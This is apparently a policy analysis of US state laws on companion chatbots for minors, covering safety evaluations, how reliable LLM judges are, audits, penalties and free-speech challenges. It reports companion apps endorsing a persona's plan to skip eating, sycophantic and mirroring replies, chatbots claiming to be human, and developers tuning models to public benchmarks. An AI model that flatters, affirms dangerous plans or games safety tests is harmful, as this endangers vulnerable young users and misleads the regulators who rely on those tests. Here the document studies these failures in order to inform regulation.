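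OpenAI's GPT-5 labeled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful, and 35.7% of Character.AI's 1,586. The harm came mostly from sympathetic replies. About 91% of Replika's replies supported or mirrored what the persona had said, and 1.4% refused or set a boundary. When a persona said it intended to do something dangerous, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. When one persona felt guilty about eating and planned to skip food for a day, Replika replied that it would support the plan.

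A regulator can reach nearly opposite conclusions about one app from two careful tests. Juneja and Lomidze found that Replika's harm rate was 62.5% in a scenario about making up for eating and 56% in one about drinking or drugs, but zero when a persona actively considered suicide. The zero is hard to reconcile with the test from Singapore, in which Replika averaged 18 red flags per conversation with a user who was planning suicide. The teams used different personas, definitions and judges, and tested at different times. Each of Juneja and Lomidze's three rates also appears to rest on only about 32 replies.

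### How reliable are the judge and the simulated user?

In the *CompanionSafe* study, Claude Sonnet 5 served as the judge and agreed closely with the people who checked it, with a kappa of 0.95 on a sample of 390 conversations. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. At the label rates in this sample, 0.95 means that Claude and the human labels differed on about six conversations. None of the ten tested models came from Anthropic, so Claude could not have favored a model from its own developer.

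Juneja and Lomidze's judge matched human labels for 86.8% of 250 replies. But if 15% of those replies were harmful, as in the full set, a judge that called everything harmless would have been right 85% of the time. If their judge also flagged as many replies as people did, its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be only about 0.5. An estimate for a whole app can still be accurate if the errors roughly cancel out, but the judge's label on any one reply is weak evidence.

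The choice of simulated user affects the results even more. When Liao and colleagues changed the model that played the user and kept the judge the same, the overall failure rate ranged from 5.1% to 18.7%. GPT-4o mini failed 46% of the time with the most effective simulated user and under 12% with the least effective. The two safest models also swapped ranks, although only a few conversations separated them.

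The team chose the simulated user that caused the most failures. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means the 28% figure is a stress-test result, not an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter harm. An operator running its own tests could choose a milder user and report a much lower figure without hiding anything.

### Could a test prove a violation?

A test could prove a violation more easily in New York than in California. New York's Article 48 forbids operators from offering unsafe features to any user whose age they have not checked. An investigator in New York who opens an account and skips the age check is such a user, so a single transcript of the chatbot claiming to feel lonely could show a violation.

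Adam's Law requires reasonable measures, so one bad reply would not by itself prove a violation. Its civil penalties also depend on the number of "affected" children, and a simulated child does not count. Test results could still help the attorney general get a court order, or show that an operator's measures were weaker than its competitors'.

A state that relied on a failure rate instead of a transcript would have to defend how the rate was measured. New York courts admit evidence from a new scientific technique only if scientists in the field generally accept the technique. An operator could point out that the rate more than triples with a different simulated user. The state would have a better case if several simulated users and graders produced the same ranking, and if people had checked every transcript it relied on.

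Detecting rare failures requires large tests. If a chatbot breaks a rule in one conversation in 200, a tester needs about 600 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once. Even if a tester sees no failures in 1,300 conversations, the true rate could still be about 0.23%, or 2,300 failures in every million conversations. Investigators could see what happened to real users in the operator's own logs, but they normally need a subpoena to get them.

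The existing tests also do not measure what the laws forbid. *CompanionSafe* has no category for flattery or sycophancy, but it has one for infidelity, in which a companion declares love for someone other than the user. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 27% of those conversations, compared with 3.8% overall, but a regulator would probably not want a chatbot to be a more faithful romantic partner to a child. The test also allows ordinary claims made in character, such as a chatbot claiming to be human while playing a fictional person. New York forbids chatbots from making that claim to minors. A state would have to write its own test from its statute.

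Filters based on such tests are not ready to enforce the rules automatically. Liao and colleagues trained a classifier, CompanionGuard, on the failures they had collected. It was better than existing filters at identifying the kind of harm, but it wrongly flagged 27% of the safe examples, many of which were difficult because they came from just before a conversation went wrong. It was also less accurate at finding harm in real companion conversations from other researchers' datasets than on the team's own test.

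### What operators must report

From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires operators to report a yearly count of crisis referrals, which will be easy to collect but hard to interpret. If an operator's count doubles, it may have twice as many users, a more sensitive classifier or more users in distress. The count would be more useful if operators also reported the number of users, the share of alerts that were correct and a sample of what the chatbot wrote after the referral.

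Adam's Law requires more. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator that admits children must summarize its tests for each kind of harm the law covers. It must also describe its methods and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why it ran no tests of its own. The last requirement makes sense because a developer can train a model to do well on a public benchmark without making it safer elsewhere. But the text in GovBuddy does not require operators to publish these assessments or send them to the state.

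An independent auditor must check whether the operator has followed the law. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before release if the chatbot comes out after that date, and operators must repeat it every two years. The operator chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The attorney general gets a summary and can request the full report for cause, while the public gets only a high-level summary.

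The law requires auditors to describe the operator's policies and the tests it ran, but not to converse with the chatbot themselves. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its own test even if that test was weak. The bill's April version would have required yearly audits, standards set by the attorney general and researcher access to anonymized audit data, but the signed law has none of these.

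Operators with less than $500 million in revenue the previous year are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps, which did much worse than the best general assistants in the Singapore test. Exempt operators must still assess risks and follow the rules on conduct.

### Reasonable measures or foreseeable capability?

Colorado and Connecticut treat occasional chatbot failures differently. Colorado's law requires "technically feasible measures" against explicit sexual content for minors and "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate emotional dependence. According to Tobey and colleagues, officials would consider which safeguards were available, how well they worked, and whether the operator had tested, monitored, corrected and documented its system under the attorney general's August 2026 proposal. Public comments were due by 26 October.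 Tobey and colleagues think the final rules could influence how courts and regulators elsewhere interpret similar wording, because other states offer little comparable guidance.

Connecticut's test is whether it is reasonably foreseeable that a chatbot offered to minors "is capable of" a listed harmful interaction. Taken literally, "capable" would cover almost any language model, because these models assign some probability to nearly any sentence. This problem led Newsom to veto AB 1064. Courts will have to use the word "foreseeable" to separate failures an operator should have expected from those that were merely possible.

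The two approaches also give operators different incentives to test. In Colorado, thorough testing would count in an operator's favor. In Connecticut, an operator that finds a failure can no longer call it unforeseeable, so its lawyers may prefer that it not test. Published results such as Juneja and Lomidze's weaken that strategy.

### Penalties and rights to sue

Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes a trend toward laws that let individuals sue, such as those in Oregon and Washington. The table compares the main remedies in California, New York and Oregon.

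| Law | Who can sue | What they can recover |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 48 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, damages, profits, and destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it |
| California, Adam's Law | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
| California, Adam's Law | A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent | Actual damages and legal fees |
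| California, SB 243 | A person injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and legal fees |
| Oregon | Individuals | $1,000 per violation |

What a law counts could matter more than the penalty for each count. If a New York court treated each flattering reply as a violation, 40 such replies to one teenager could in theory cost $1 million. California would count the same 40 replies as one affected child, but a negligent failure that reached 10,000 children there could cost up to $50 million.

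Adam's Law lets families sue over breaches of its rules on the crisis protocol, default settings, notices and forbidden conduct, but not over a missing audit. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to "serious emotional distress", so smaller effects like those in the sycophancy experiments would not support a claim.

New York removed private lawsuits from its bill before it passed. An earlier version let injured users seek punitive damages and presumed that the chatbot had caused a minor's self-harm unless the company proved otherwise. The signed text in New York State Senate records leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can also prohibit more features by regulation. The attorney general's office worked on the bill too, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Enforcement will therefore depend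 on how much staff and money that one office devotes to it.

By early December 2026, neither New York nor California appears to have announced an enforcement action under a chatbot law. States have instead used older consumer protection statutes. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight other states followed in October, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states had already used this approach against social media companies. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety shortly before the October suits, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

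### Do the bans catch tutoring and ordinary help?

The Business Council, which represents employers in New York, objects in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the state's bans would cover tutoring programs, reading aids, shopping assistants and coding tools. Its example is a tutoring program that tells a student, "I think you did a great job on that answer." It also warns that poorer students would lose the most, because they may use such tools in place of a private tutor.

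Some of these objections no longer apply, because the Council was writing about an earlier version that barred a chatbot from calling itself "I", and legislators removed that ban. The tutor example still holds, since "I think" presents the praise as a personal opinion. An operator could comply by having the tutor explain why the answer is correct, which might teach the student more.

Other parts of the signed law create a bigger problem for tutoring chatbots. A chatbot may not imply that it has a professional relationship with a minor or that it is an authority figure, and a tutor arguably does both. The law has no exemption for education, and its narrow exemption for research and technical assistance does not cover the general assistants many students use.

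Supporters say the law should cover general assistants. Common Sense Media's *Advanced AI Chatbots*, a fact sheet for legislators, points out that more young people use general chatbots than companion apps and that both can cause the same harms. It argues that a child who first uses a chatbot for homework and then moves on to personal problems is more likely to treat its replies as advice from a trusted friend. Adam Raine, who first used ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork, fits this description.

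This is a good reason to cover general assistants, but not to apply the same restrictions to a question about algebra as to a conversation about loneliness. Legislators could have exempted schoolwork and applied the bans once the conversation turned personal. The operator would then need a classifier to detect the change, and the classifier would sometimes be wrong.

### Are the rules too vague?

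American courts can strike down a law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials too much freedom to decide whom to punish. New York's ban on "flattery or sycophancy" is clearly open to such a challenge because the law does not define those terms. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

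The Assembly debate suggests a narrower meaning of sycophancy. Citizen Portal, which summarizes public meetings, describes it in its account of the debate as "repeated, uncritical reinforcement". If a court adopted that meaning, a tutor's praise for one good answer would not count. But the statute forbids the behavior "at any point" in an interaction, which fits poorly with requiring repetition. The attorney general could reduce the uncertainty by issuing rules with examples.

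Courts may object to vague rules. In 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled on another California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. It refused to strike down the whole law as a restriction on speech, but it found vagueness problems in some provisions because they depended on what might be detrimental to a child. The California Senate Judiciary Committee concluded that the chatbot bill's advertising rules avoid this problem because they are clear prohibitions. The same reasoning supports Adam's Law's restriction on claiming to be human, but gives less support to the restriction on praise "disproportionate to the context", which requires a judgment about every compliment.

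### Free speech

Notices are the easiest of these measures to defend against a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. The committee explains that governments can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" that prevents deception. The notice "You are talking to an AI" fits that description, but a health warning is more debatable. In November 2026 the technology trade group NetChoice sued New York over a law that requires warning messages on social media (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

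Bans on what a chatbot may say are harder to defend, and the committee's free speech analysis covered only the notices and advertising rules. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Setzer case declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. If other courts treat it as speech, a ban on opinions or expressions of affection would restrict speech because of its content, and a state would normally need a very strong justification for that.

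Protecting children can justify a restriction in principle, but the state must also show that the restriction fits the danger. California could cite the evidence on sexual messages or encouragement of suicide with some confidence. New York would have more trouble justifying a ban on chatbots expressing any personal opinion, since nobody has shown that a chatbot harms teenagers by saying it prefers one poem to another.

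AI companies are willing to bring such cases. In July 2026 xAI, the maker of Grok, sued to block Minnesota's ban on technology that digitally undresses people in photographs. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the blog Techdirt, condemn the technology but consider the ban far too broad.

Rulings on social media laws give conflicting signals about time limits and age checks:

- In February 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked Virginia's one-hour default limit for users under 16, according to Kalau (2026), in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*. California's limits for chatbots are similar.
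- In June another judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rules for social media but let stand a requirement for tools that let parents monitor an account, as MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports.
- The same month, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its social media restrictions for minors, according to Masnick and Gellis, who disagree with the ruling. The Supreme Court had upheld age checks for pornographic websites in 2025.

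None of these cases concerned chatbots. A judge might see a limit on companion use as less of a burden than a limit on social media, where teenagers speak to each other and read the news. But students also use general assistants to look things up, which makes a two-hour cap on ChatGPT harder to defend than one on a romantic companion. Each of the autumn laws covers both kinds of product. Both laws have severability clauses, so if a court strikes down one provision, the rest can survive.

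### The threat from Washington

Congress can override state laws (pre-emption), but by early December 2026 it had not overridden state chatbot laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the one President Trump signed in December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to replace them.

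The order said the proposed federal law should not pre-empt child safety protections. The two autumn laws would probably benefit from this exception, while notices for adults and Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human would be more exposed to pre-emption. Pre-emption on these terms would therefore widen the gap between the protections minors and adults receive.

Party loyalty has not stopped states from acting. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, like the president. They rely on general consumer protection statutes, which a federal law aimed at AI regulation might leave in place.

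### Product liability suits

In a product liability suit, the plaintiff argues that a defective design or a missing warning caused an injury, which does not depend on a definition of sycophancy or a companion chatbot. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Both adults and children can sue, and their lawyers can demand internal documents that no chatbot law makes public.

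Multi-turn evaluations could help in these cases by showing that a safer design was possible. If one model fails in 5% of test conversations and another fails in 58%, the second model's developer cannot easily claim that such failures are unavoidable. It could still argue that the safer model was more expensive or did not exist when the injury happened.

But a suit starts only after someone has been hurt, and the plaintiff must prove causation, which is the hardest question in the suicide and delusion cases. Suits are also slow. A year after Adam Raine's parents sued, their case was still well short of trial. A settlement can compensate a family without establishing what other companies must do, as happened in the Setzer case. Liability therefore works better as a supplement to safety rules than as a replacement. Adam's Law preserves liability by stating that the law's duties add to those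 under other laws.

### China's draft duty to detect dependence

China has proposed a duty that Tobey and colleagues do not list for any of the twelve American states. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up would tell the user to take a break. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation. The final rules may differ from this draft.

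The draft duty to assess dependence applies to adults as well as minors, and it concerns the user's condition. It could therefore cover someone who has become isolated through months of friendly, harmless-looking conversation. The American lists of forbidden sentences would not cover that person.

It would also be difficult to apply. Someone who spends long hours with a chatbot may be dependent on it, or may be using it to write a novel. If 2% of users were dependent and a classifier had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about one alert in six would be correct. To produce those alerts, the provider would have to monitor every user's emotional state. Many Americans would object to that even from a company they trusted, and more so if the government could demand the results.
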